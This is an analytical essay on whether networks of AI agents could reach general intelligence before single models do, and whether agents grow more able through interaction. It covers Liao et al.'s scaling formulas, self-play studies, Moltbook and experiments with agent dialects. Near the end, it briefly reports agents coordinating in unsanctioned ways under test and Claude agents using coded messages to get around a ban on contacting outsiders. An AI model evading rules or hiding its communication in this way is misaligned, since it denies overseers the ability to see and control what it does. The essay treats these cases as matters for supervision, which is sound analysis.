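The argument starts from the *curse of dimensionality*. Suppose a learner needs an example for every combination of ten values of each quantity that might affect an answer. With one quantity it needs 10 examples, with two it needs 100, and with 20 it needs 10²⁰, far more than anyone could collect. A specialist whose task involves only four quantities needs 10,000.

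Let $N$ be the total number of training examples, $D$ the number of quantities the single learner has to deal with, $K$ the number of specialists, and $d$ the number of quantities in each specialist's task. Leaving out constants, Liao and colleagues' estimates of the errors are

$$E_{\text{one}} \approx N^{-1/D}, \qquad E_{\text{specialists}} \approx K\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)^{-1/d}$$

Each specialist gets only $N/K$ examples, and the formula adds up the errors of all $K$ specialists. The following figures are for $D = 20$, $d = 4$ and $K = 10$, with every constant set to one.

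| Training examples | One learner's error | Ten specialists' error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 1.8 million | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100 million | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The specialists do worse at first because they split the data among themselves, but they do better than the single learner beyond about 1.8 million examples. Halving the error takes about a million times as much data (2²⁰) for the single learner and 16 times as much (2⁴) for the specialists.

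Adding the specialists' errors overstates their combined error when each question goes to only one of them. The expected error is then the average of their errors, which at a million examples is 0.056 instead of 0.56. So if the assumptions are right, the specialists' advantage is larger than the formula gives.

### What the single learner isn't allowed to find

Liao and colleagues describe real tasks as simple underneath, each depending on a few quantities hidden among many. The formula for the specialists uses this simplicity. The most important assumption is that the single learner has no information about it and must cover all 20 dimensions.

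A large model might work out by itself which four quantities matter for each task. It would then face the same ten small problems as the specialists and could do as well. It might do better if the tasks have something in common, because it could apply what it learned from one to another. The mathematics therefore shows the benefit of discovering how problems divide, but not that this discovery requires separate agents.

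Liao and colleagues give another reason, the "Average Trap", to expect a single model to do worse. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, and translation works best when that number is 0 and arithmetic when it is 10. A model that does both must settle somewhere in between and will do neither perfectly.

But large models have billions of adjustable numbers, and many combinations of them may suit the same task, so one combination could suit both tasks. Liao and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming that any small change to a task's best combination makes the result worse. Elsewhere, they assume a model large enough to fit all of its training data. Such a model has a combination that works for both tasks, at least on the training examples.

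### Sending each task to the right agent

The specialists' formula also leaves out the errors of the *router*, the program that decides which specialist gets each task. Liao and colleagues calculate these separately, multiplying the chance of choosing the wrong specialist by the harm this does. If the router is a neural network trained on $R$ examples to choose among $K$ specialists, its error rate is proportional to $\sqrt{K/R}$. With 100,000 examples and the constant set to one, it misdirects 1% of tasks when there are ten specialists and 10% when there are 1,000. Each mistake also does more harm when there are more specialists, because narrower specialists are less useful outside their subjects.

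According to Liao and colleagues, a router built from decision trees works better with large numbers of specialists but is worse at separating tasks with complicated boundaries. They conclude that an intermediate number of specialists is best. In their formula as written, however, the specialists' error and the routing error both grow with $K$, so using more than one specialist is best only if dividing the work more finely also makes each task simpler by lowering $d$.

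Routing tasks would be harder in an open population than in the formula. Agents with different owners may exaggerate their skills to get work, and a new kind of task may have no suitable specialist.

Finally, the argument assumes that tasks divide cleanly, but an insurance appeal often doesn't. Whether "six weeks of conservative treatment" includes exercises at home is a question about the policy, but the agent reading the policy will think to ask it only if it knows what is in the medical records, which another agent is reading. If the two agents have to discuss every such point, they are no longer working on separate problems.

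### Specialists inside one model

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Drexler describes an early translation system with thousands of these experts, which came to specialise in different aspects of language during training without being assigned roles. A single model can therefore have specialists of its own, which is the obvious objection to Liao and colleagues.

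Proponents of agent networks reply that mixture-of-experts models support their case, since both designs succeed by sending work to specialised parts. They also see three advantages for networks of agents. An agent can reason over several steps, while an expert inside a model only contributes to a single pass through it. Agents can be arranged in many ways, while a mixture-of-experts model has one router with a row of experts. A network can also revise its work, use tools and look things up.

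These differences explain why an agent is better than a bare mixture-of-experts model, but not why many agents are better than one. A single agent built on such a model has most of the same advantages, because it can also use tools and play several roles in turn.

### Why teams fail, according to Liao and colleagues

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that teams of agents often do badly. They blame the way people organise them, and extend their mathematics to show how the organisation matters. When agents pass work to one another, the total error becomes roughly

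$$E \approx C\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)^{-1/d}$$

where $C$ measures how strongly each agent's mistakes affect the final result.

Suppose ten agents work in a chain. If each agent passes on the errors it receives unchanged, $C$ is 10. If each removes a fifth of the error it receives, $C$ falls to about 4.5, and if each increases it by a fifth, $C$ rises to about 26. With the same numbers as before, the team that reduces errors overtakes the single learner at about 31,000 examples, while the team that increases them needs about 210 million. Liao and colleagues therefore recommend checks after long chains of work and before important decisions.

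This is useful advice for designers, and it could explain why teams that look similar get such different results. It is weaker as a defence of networks because it gives no way to measure $C$ before building the team, so a supporter can blame any failure on a bad arrangement. Liao and colleagues also say that most current systems only follow steps that people fixed in advance. If so, neither the failures nor the successes of these systems are good evidence of what a better network could do without such planning.

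### Methods that complement one another

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that major discoveries are more likely to come from diverse teams of AI agents than from one superintelligent agent. Their argument doesn't depend on any member of the team being bad at learning. They rely partly on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, on sufficiently difficult problems, a diverse group can be expected to do better than a group of the best individuals.

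A small puzzle shows how this can happen. Two agents look for the highest number in this row, starting from the left:

3, 5, 2, 1, 8, 4, 9, 7, 6, 2

Ana's agent and Ben's agent both start at 3 in a row of numbers, and each moves only if it sees a higher number. Ana's can look one or two places ahead, and Ben's can look exactly three. Alone, Ana's agent moves to 5 and gets stuck because the next two numbers are lower, while Ben's sees only a 1 and never moves. If they take turns, each starting where the other stopped, Ana's agent reaches 5, Ben's moves from there to 8, and Ana's goes on to 9, the highest number in the row.

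Singer and Garzino Demo find the same pattern in the discovery of DNA's structure, where James Watson and Francis Crick built their model using Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data. Diversity can also keep an unpopular idea alive. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers, and research on the idea almost stopped. A few people continued and proved it right. Groups can let some members take risks while others guard against mistakes, and one researcher would find it difficult to do both.

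A single agent that can look one, two or three places ahead would solve the puzzle alone. The group has an advantage only if its members use methods that no single agent has or would think to combine. Copies of one model probably don't differ in this way, and Singer and Garzino Demo agree that today's multi-agent systems lack much of the diversity they want. Every researcher in their historical examples already had general intelligence, so the examples show that a group can achieve more than its members could alone, but not that narrow members can form a generally intelligent group.

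### A company

Tomašev and colleagues compare a network of agents to a company, which can act as one even though it has many members. They draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. Suppose three agents decide whether to cover a scan, which requires both completed physiotherapy and a valid doctor's order:

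| Agent | Physiotherapy completed? | Order valid? | Cover the scan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on each of the two conditions and then applies the rule, this procedure leads it to cover the scan, even though two of its three members would refuse.

A group is an agent in its own right if it forms and pursues its own positions (*group agency*). Such a group can still be narrow, for example if it can only make decisions about scans. General intelligence depends on how many kinds of problem the group can solve or learn to solve.

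A large company can solve an enormous range of problems, but its staff are people, who already have general intelligence. When something happens that no job description covers, somebody usually notices and finds a colleague who can help. Companies rely on this so much that workers in a labour dispute can slow the work down by doing only what their contracts require, a tactic called "work-to-rule". A company of narrow agents would have this problem all the time, because its agents could do only the tasks they were built for.

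Genewein and colleagues set the level for AGI at roughly one person of median ability, so a network doesn't need to match a whole company to qualify. In the companies of AI agents they discuss, each member is already an AGI, which makes it much easier to see how the group could be generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues need to show something harder, that agents without general intelligence can form a group that has it.

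### A market

A market can also use more knowledge than any one participant has. If a factory that makes contrast dye for scans shuts down, the dye's price rises, and hospitals use less of it without knowing why it is scarce. Tomašev and colleagues think that agents trading with one another might combine their knowledge in a similar way.

But nobody can give a market an arbitrary task. It can ration dye, but it can't study a patient's case or notice that it has misunderstood a question. Legg and Hutter's formula applies to a system that chooses actions and receives rewards, and a market as a whole doesn't clearly do either. Individual buyers can give tasks to agents they find in a market, so the market seems better understood as a place where a generally intelligent network might form than as the intelligence itself.

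At one point Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI as a "state of affairs", an economy of agents in which people mainly coordinate the work and check the results. If choosing the agents, dividing the tasks and catching mistakes require general intelligence, the people in this economy still supply much of it.

### A network that hires people

Suppose a network of agents pays a courier to collect medical records, a doctor to sign a form and a radiologist to interpret a scan. The courier does physical work, which many definitions of AGI leave out. The doctor provides legal authority. The radiologist provides a cognitive ability that the network lacks, so relying on the radiologist should count against the network's generality.

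Tomašev and colleagues accept that human help could make patchwork AGI trivial. A program that forwarded every question to a clever person would pass any test. They would still count a network as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if it hired people only for physical work or narrow expert tasks and set all the goals and did all the coordinating itself. This standard is stricter than their description of an economy in which people do the coordinating, since it would exclude that economy.

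Their condition excludes the program that forwards everything, but it could admit a network that hires a different expert for every difficult question. An evaluator could therefore report two results, one with hired help and one without. If the network solves 900 of 1,000 varied tasks with people's help and 400 without it, it is good at finding help but much less good at doing the work itself. Knowing whom to ask is a real ability that people use constantly, but hiring an expert does not mean the network has learned what the expert knows.

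### Whose intelligence it is

Another complaint is that the idea is trivial, because every intelligent system has parts, and single neurons obviously can't think. But patchwork AGI predicts a period when networks of separately built agents are generally intelligent and no individual agent is, which could turn out to be false. It also suggests that safety tests should cover groups of agents, including groups that nobody set out to build.

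The boundary between one agent and many can still be arbitrary. If a single program starts a thousand copies of a model to answer a question, an observer could call the result either a network or one large agent. Genewein and colleagues accept that a single superintelligence could consist of millions of copies. Patchwork AGI is easiest to distinguish from a single agent when its agents have different developers and owners, as in the scan example.

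A critic might also credit whoever designed the orchestrator, especially if that person planned how to divide the work. Tasks without such a plan would be a fairer test.

The network might pass because its orchestrator, itself an AI agent, can divide any new problem, choose suitable helpers and recognise bad work. That orchestrator would need to understand many subjects and might be close to general intelligence on its own. Tomašev and colleagues say that a better orchestrator could suddenly turn a network into a patchwork AGI. This is possible, but it would be hard to tell how much of the general intelligence came from the network and how much from the new orchestrator. Evaluators could find out by testing the orchestrator alone, with its helpers' tools and the network's whole computing budget.

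Tomašev and colleagues also think a general network could form without an orchestrator, if agents find one another through directories and buy the skills they need. There is some evidence that agents can organise themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documented unsanctioned, large-scale coordination among OpenAI agents under test. This coordination shows that agents can sustain a joint effort without a plan from their developer, which weakens the objection that a designer must deserve the credit for what a network does. It isn't evidence of general ability, because the work was all of one technical kind. It also doesn't show that the group could do anything a single agent couldn't have done with the same time and computing power.

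### Whether one model gets there first

Better models could make patchwork AGI unnecessary. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no individual model had come close to the full set of abilities that AGI needs. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra could finish software tasks that take a person about a work week and could learn unfamiliar games. Gaps remain, but the next model may be able to do alone what now takes several agents.

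Networks improve along with their members. A network that includes the best available agent can always give it the whole task, so in principle the network never has to do worse than that agent. This doesn't support the hypothesis, though, because if the network becomes general only when its best member does, the general intelligence belongs to that member.

To become generally intelligent before any single agent does, a network has to be more capable than its best member, and that lead may not last long. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task a single agent can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, single agents would take 3.6 months to match a team that can do tasks twice as long as its best member can, and about seven months to match one that can do tasks four times as long. Task length is only a rough guide to general ability, and some gaps, such as the lack of lasting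 memory, may take much longer to close. A network would have its best chance of becoming general first if single models continued to lack such an ability and other agents could supply it.

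## Whether agents become more able by dealing with one another

A network can make up for a skill an agent lacks without the agent learning it. If a patient's agent passes every phone call in Portuguese to a translator, the agent knows no more Portuguese after a hundred calls than before the first. The causal claim about agents and AGI is that dealing with others makes an agent more able even when it later works alone.

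### What can change in an agent

Suppose an insurer's agent says that physiotherapy notes count only if they give the date of each session. The patient's agent can apply the rule right away by asking the clinic for the dates. The harness can also save the rule as a note, so that the agent includes the dates from the start next time. Or the developer can train the model on many such exchanges, after which the agent might anticipate similar conditions from insurers it has never dealt with.

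A small addition to the earlier formula for an agent's decisions shows where each change takes place:

$$\alpha_t = \pi_\theta(h_t, m)$$

The history $h_t$ grows during a conversation. The notes $m$ last from one run to the next and can include skills, such as a program that worked before. Training sets the *weights* $\theta$, the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds to any history or notes.

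In 2026, every deployed agent adapts within a conversation, and many also save notes. In the AI Village, for example, agents pursue shared goals such as reducing global poverty, and each has memory files and its own virtual computer. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the project has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight. An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works. They change when the developer trains a new version, which may or may not learn from the agent's conversations.

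Notes are useful, but they preserve mistakes as well as facts. If an insurer's agent wrongly says that appeals are due within 60 days, an agent that saves this in a note can repeat the error in later cases. The agent using the notes also has to find the right one and recognise when it applies, and how well it does this depends on its model's weights.

People learn on the job, so critics see agents' lack of lasting learning as a gap between them and AGI. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as broad, human-level reasoning and learning across domains without retraining for each task. It argues that language models lack persistent memory and real-time adaptation, and that making the models larger won't provide either. GPT-6 Astra has since adapted to unfamiliar games as it played, but it kept nothing after a run ended, so only the criticism about memory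 still holds.

An agent whose weights are fixed can get a fact or a written procedure from another agent, but it could also get these from a web page. The claim that dealing with other agents makes an agent more able is therefore most likely to hold during training, when its weights change.

### An opponent that keeps improving

A model learns little from problems it always or never solves, so developers need a steady supply of problems of the right difficulty. In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve whenever it improves.

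The arithmetic of training shows why this helps. Let the result $R$ of a game be 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and let $b$ be the player's average result. A common method adjusts the weights in proportion to the difference:

$$A = R - b$$

A player that always beats a weak opponent has an average result of 1, so $A = 0$ for each further win and the player learns nothing from it. The same is true of a player that always loses. Against an equal opponent the average is 0, so $A$ is 1 after a win and −1 after a loss.

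In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and within a day of playing against itself it was better than any person at each. But it trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. An improving opponent provides harder problems, though they can all be of the same narrow kind.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents of 2019 learned a wider variety of strategies. They played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps, and received rewards only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over using ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the search began. The seekers found a way to ride on top of a box to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too. This took hundreds of millions of games. The researchers also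 tried the agents on five other tasks involving memory and moving objects, and practice at hide-and-seek helped with three.

In the same year, Joel Leibo and three colleagues at DeepMind argued more generally that social interaction drives innovation because solving one social problem often creates another, a process they called an *autocurriculum*. They added that the problems become more complex only under certain conditions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who learns to beat rock with paper soon meets scissors and has to go back to rock, so neither player ever needs a more complex strategy.

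### From tic-tac-toe to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether self-play makes language models better at anything besides the games. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. It saw no mathematics problems during this training. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. They averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics.

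| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, so all of these models are small. The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, made large gains. Llama, which had already had that training, gained only 2.0 points. The DeepSeek model, which had already been trained on reasoning problems, gained 1.4.

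Ordinary training may therefore provide much of the same benefit. Results on games also suggest this. Across six types of game against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a base model won 18.7% of games before self-play and 59.5% after it, while an ordinary instruction-trained model won 57.6% without any self-play.

The improving opponent mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed one, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the trained model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Training against random moves made the model worse. In self-play, the model won about half its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, but two players who had learned nothing would also split their games evenly, so the reasoning scores are better evidence of progress.

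These comparisons vary the opponent but don't include a model that spent the same time training alone on mathematics. Liu and colleagues mention two projects that used no opponent. In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding tasks. In ViGaL, a model that trained alone on visual games also got better at mathematics. Practice in reasoning may therefore matter more than having another player.

Playing poker could help a model with mathematics by teaching it habits that both require. A Kuhn poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet can work out that calling loses two chips and folding loses one. GPT-4.1 found such case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions from late in training. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. The explanation is plausible, but these percentages don't show that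 the habits caused the higher scores.

Self-play can also make a model less able. Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so the researchers kept a separate average result $b$ for each side. If the first player's average is 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4, a win gives the first player $A = 0.6$ and the second $A = 1.4$. Without separate averages, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%.

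Training on games can thus improve reasoning on other tasks, which the bargaining experiments did not test. But the evidence comes from models with at most eight billion parameters, and the gains were smallest where ordinary training had already produced most of the improvement. No one yet knows whether this kind of self-play would improve a model as capable as Astra.

### Several voices in one model

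Other agents might also help by raising objections that one agent would miss, but a single model can learn to raise them itself. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, and Kim, Lai and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) that this text often resembles a conversation.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems to several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share the same base model. Only R1 had the extra training that makes a reasoning model. It was about 35 percentage points more likely than V3 to ask and answer its own questions, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the text. In one chemistry problem, R1 corrected itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." On the same problem, V3 reasoned in a single voice, never corrected itself and got the wrong answer.

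To test whether the conversation helps, the researchers found a pattern of activity inside a smaller reasoning model that goes with words such as "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model's success rate rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they weakened the pattern instead, the rate fell to 23.8%.

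But the researchers picked that pattern from many candidates. Strengthening a random conversational pattern did only about four points better than strengthening a random pattern unrelated to conversation. So the doubling may come more from the habit of stopping to reconsider than from conversation in general.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues rewarded a model with three billion parameters only for correct answers in the right format. Its reasoning began to include self-questioning and opposing approaches. Models first trained on written dialogues also learned Countdown faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems, with success rates of 38% and 28% after 40 steps of training. The researchers acknowledge that the models were small and the tasks simple.

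One model can therefore get some of the benefit of a debate without separate agents. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining it. The answer makes little difference to the causal claim, because one set of weights produces all the voices either way. But a simulated voice can't supply facts that only another party has, such as whether the insurer has lost the physiotherapy notes.

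### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a message board for agents, brought together far more agents than any experiment could. If contact alone makes agents learn from one another, their behaviour should change after they read other agents' posts or receive votes.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such changes in the site's first weeks, when it already had more than two million registered agents. They represented each post as a list of numbers, so that posts with similar content lie close together. For an agent's current set of posts, such as ten in a row, they found the centre of the 30% with the best votes and the centre of the 30% with the worst. They then calculated

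$$NP = \Delta_{\text{bottom}} - \Delta_{\text{top}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in the agent's distance from that centre between the current set of posts and the next. Suppose the distance from the popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the distance from the unpopular ones rises from 0.30 to 0.32. Then $NP$ is 0.02 − (−0.05), or 0.07, and the agent has moved toward what others liked.

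On average, the agents' scores were about zero, and they looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. After an agent commented on a post, its later posts also moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day. The agents that posted the most changed the least. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence" and suggest that an agent's posts depend mainly on its model and its initial instructions.

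Their method measures what agents write about and how they phrase it, not what they can do. An agent could learn from a thread how to fix a software bug yet keep posting about the same subjects. The absence of influence is also disputed, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents did shift toward the kind of content that got upvotes.

It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that people with an access key could post as any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed. According to Exame, the security company Wiz estimated that about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million of the agents, an average of 88 each. An agent whose owner has told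 it to promote a product will probably keep doing so regardless of the votes.

Moltbook therefore gives no good evidence that agents become more able by dealing with one another. It also doesn't show that they can't, because most agents there had no common task and no reason to improve.

### Eight worlds with their own slang

Agents with shared work did influence one another in an experiment by Emergence AI, an American startup that builds infrastructure for multi-agent systems. The company created eight virtual worlds with ten agents each. Seven worlds each used one developer's model, and the eighth mixed several. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents managed resources, made tools and voted on decisions for 16 days in most worlds, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*.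 The study has not been peer-reviewed.

Individual agents came up with expressions that others adopted, though nobody had told them to invent a language. One Anthropic agent wrote of "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time." "Cold hands" was the agents' term for independent reviewers, so the agent probably meant that three reviews had made the work more accurate. In the Mistral world, agents used the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times to mean that the record preserved everyone's past actions.

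The Insider explains that language models judged whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning, though some news reports described a secret language that baffled people. By that measure, 40% of messages were unclear in the Gemini world, 35% in OpenAI's and 30% in Claude's. Exame gives higher figures for the first days, about 55%, 50% and more than 40%. Neither set of figures measures how many messages a person would fail to understand after learning the slang.

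The slang may partly reflect habits that copies of one model share. Downes (2026) notes in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* that agents used less slang when different models took part.

Agents can invent a new expression without gaining a new ability. Suppose a patient's agent and an insurer's agent exchange the phrase "covered with prior approval" so often that they replace it with "amber". Their messages get shorter, but both could already recognise a conditional yes. Much weaker systems have invented shorthand too. Facebook's negotiating chatbots drifted into a compressed, repetitive form of English in 2017, according to Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026).

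A convention can still make its users more able, as Arabic numerals did by making long multiplication much easier than with Roman ones. To test for this, an experimenter could give two teams of the same agents the same new tasks and budget, but let only one team use the vocabulary. The vocabulary adds an ability if that team solves tasks that the other can't.

*GlossoGen* (2026), a project led by Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby, comes closer to showing a useful convention. Schmidt Sciences introduces it in *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026). The project's agents respond to a simulated emergency, each with different information. They developed new languages when they could exchange only a limited amount of text, could review what had happened after each attempt, and used sufficiently capable models. The languages had rules for forming new words and sentences. Newcomers could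 learn them, including some agents whose models were too weak to invent such a language. Those agents learned from others a way to communicate, but did not gain a general improvement in reasoning.

Satya Nitta, who leads Emergence, told the journal Science there was clear evidence that the agents in its worlds were trying to be less transparent. According to the study, however, shared jargon alone doesn't show an intention to hide anything. Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* describes a more worrying case, in which Claude agents that had been banned from contacting outsiders reportedly stopped using the word "contact" and continued in coded messages. If so, the agents used language skills they already had to get around a rule, which is a problem for supervision but doesn't show that they had become more capable.

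### The comparison with people

The human example is the main reason to expect social contact to produce intelligence. According to the *social-brain hypothesis*, higher intelligence evolved mainly because living with others is mentally demanding. An individual has to remember who helped whom, guess what others intend and notice when they cheat. The *cumulative-culture hypothesis* emphasises learning from others. Each generation inherits earlier discoveries and adds to them, so a modern doctor can do things that no one could have invented alone. In a New York Times interview that The Indian Express republished, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that people should not compare an AI agent's abilities to a single person's intelligence, because human knowledge is collective.

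The social-brain hypothesis is a poor analogy for agents in use. Brains changed over many generations because individuals who coped better with others had more surviving offspring. Putting a million agents in contact doesn't change their model if its weights are fixed. Self-play during training is a better analogy because the results of each game change the weights.

Cumulative culture is a closer match, since people pass on much of it through language and records. Agents have an advantage, because a harness can copy a note or a program perfectly to a million agents at once. *GlossoGen* describes its results as an early form of cumulative cultural evolution. But the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises caution about applying human concepts such as collective intelligence to groups of agents.

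Unlike a newcomer to a society, a language model has trained on centuries of human writing, so it already has much of what the newcomer would need to learn from others. Dealing with other agents that trained on the same writing may add little to its abilities.

The other difference is that using a procedure changes a human learner but not an agent with fixed weights. An apprentice who follows a written procedure for insurance appeals gradually comes to understand why it works, and can then improve it or apply the idea to a different problem. The agent has to read the procedure again for every case. Its library of procedures may grow for years, but the model that reads them doesn't get better at understanding them. Once the library contains more than the model can find, read and apply, adding to it is of little use.

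A developer can remove this limit by training the next model on records of the agents' work. The new model could then understand what the old one only looked up. It would learn from the agents' dealings with one another, but only from those the developer chose to include.
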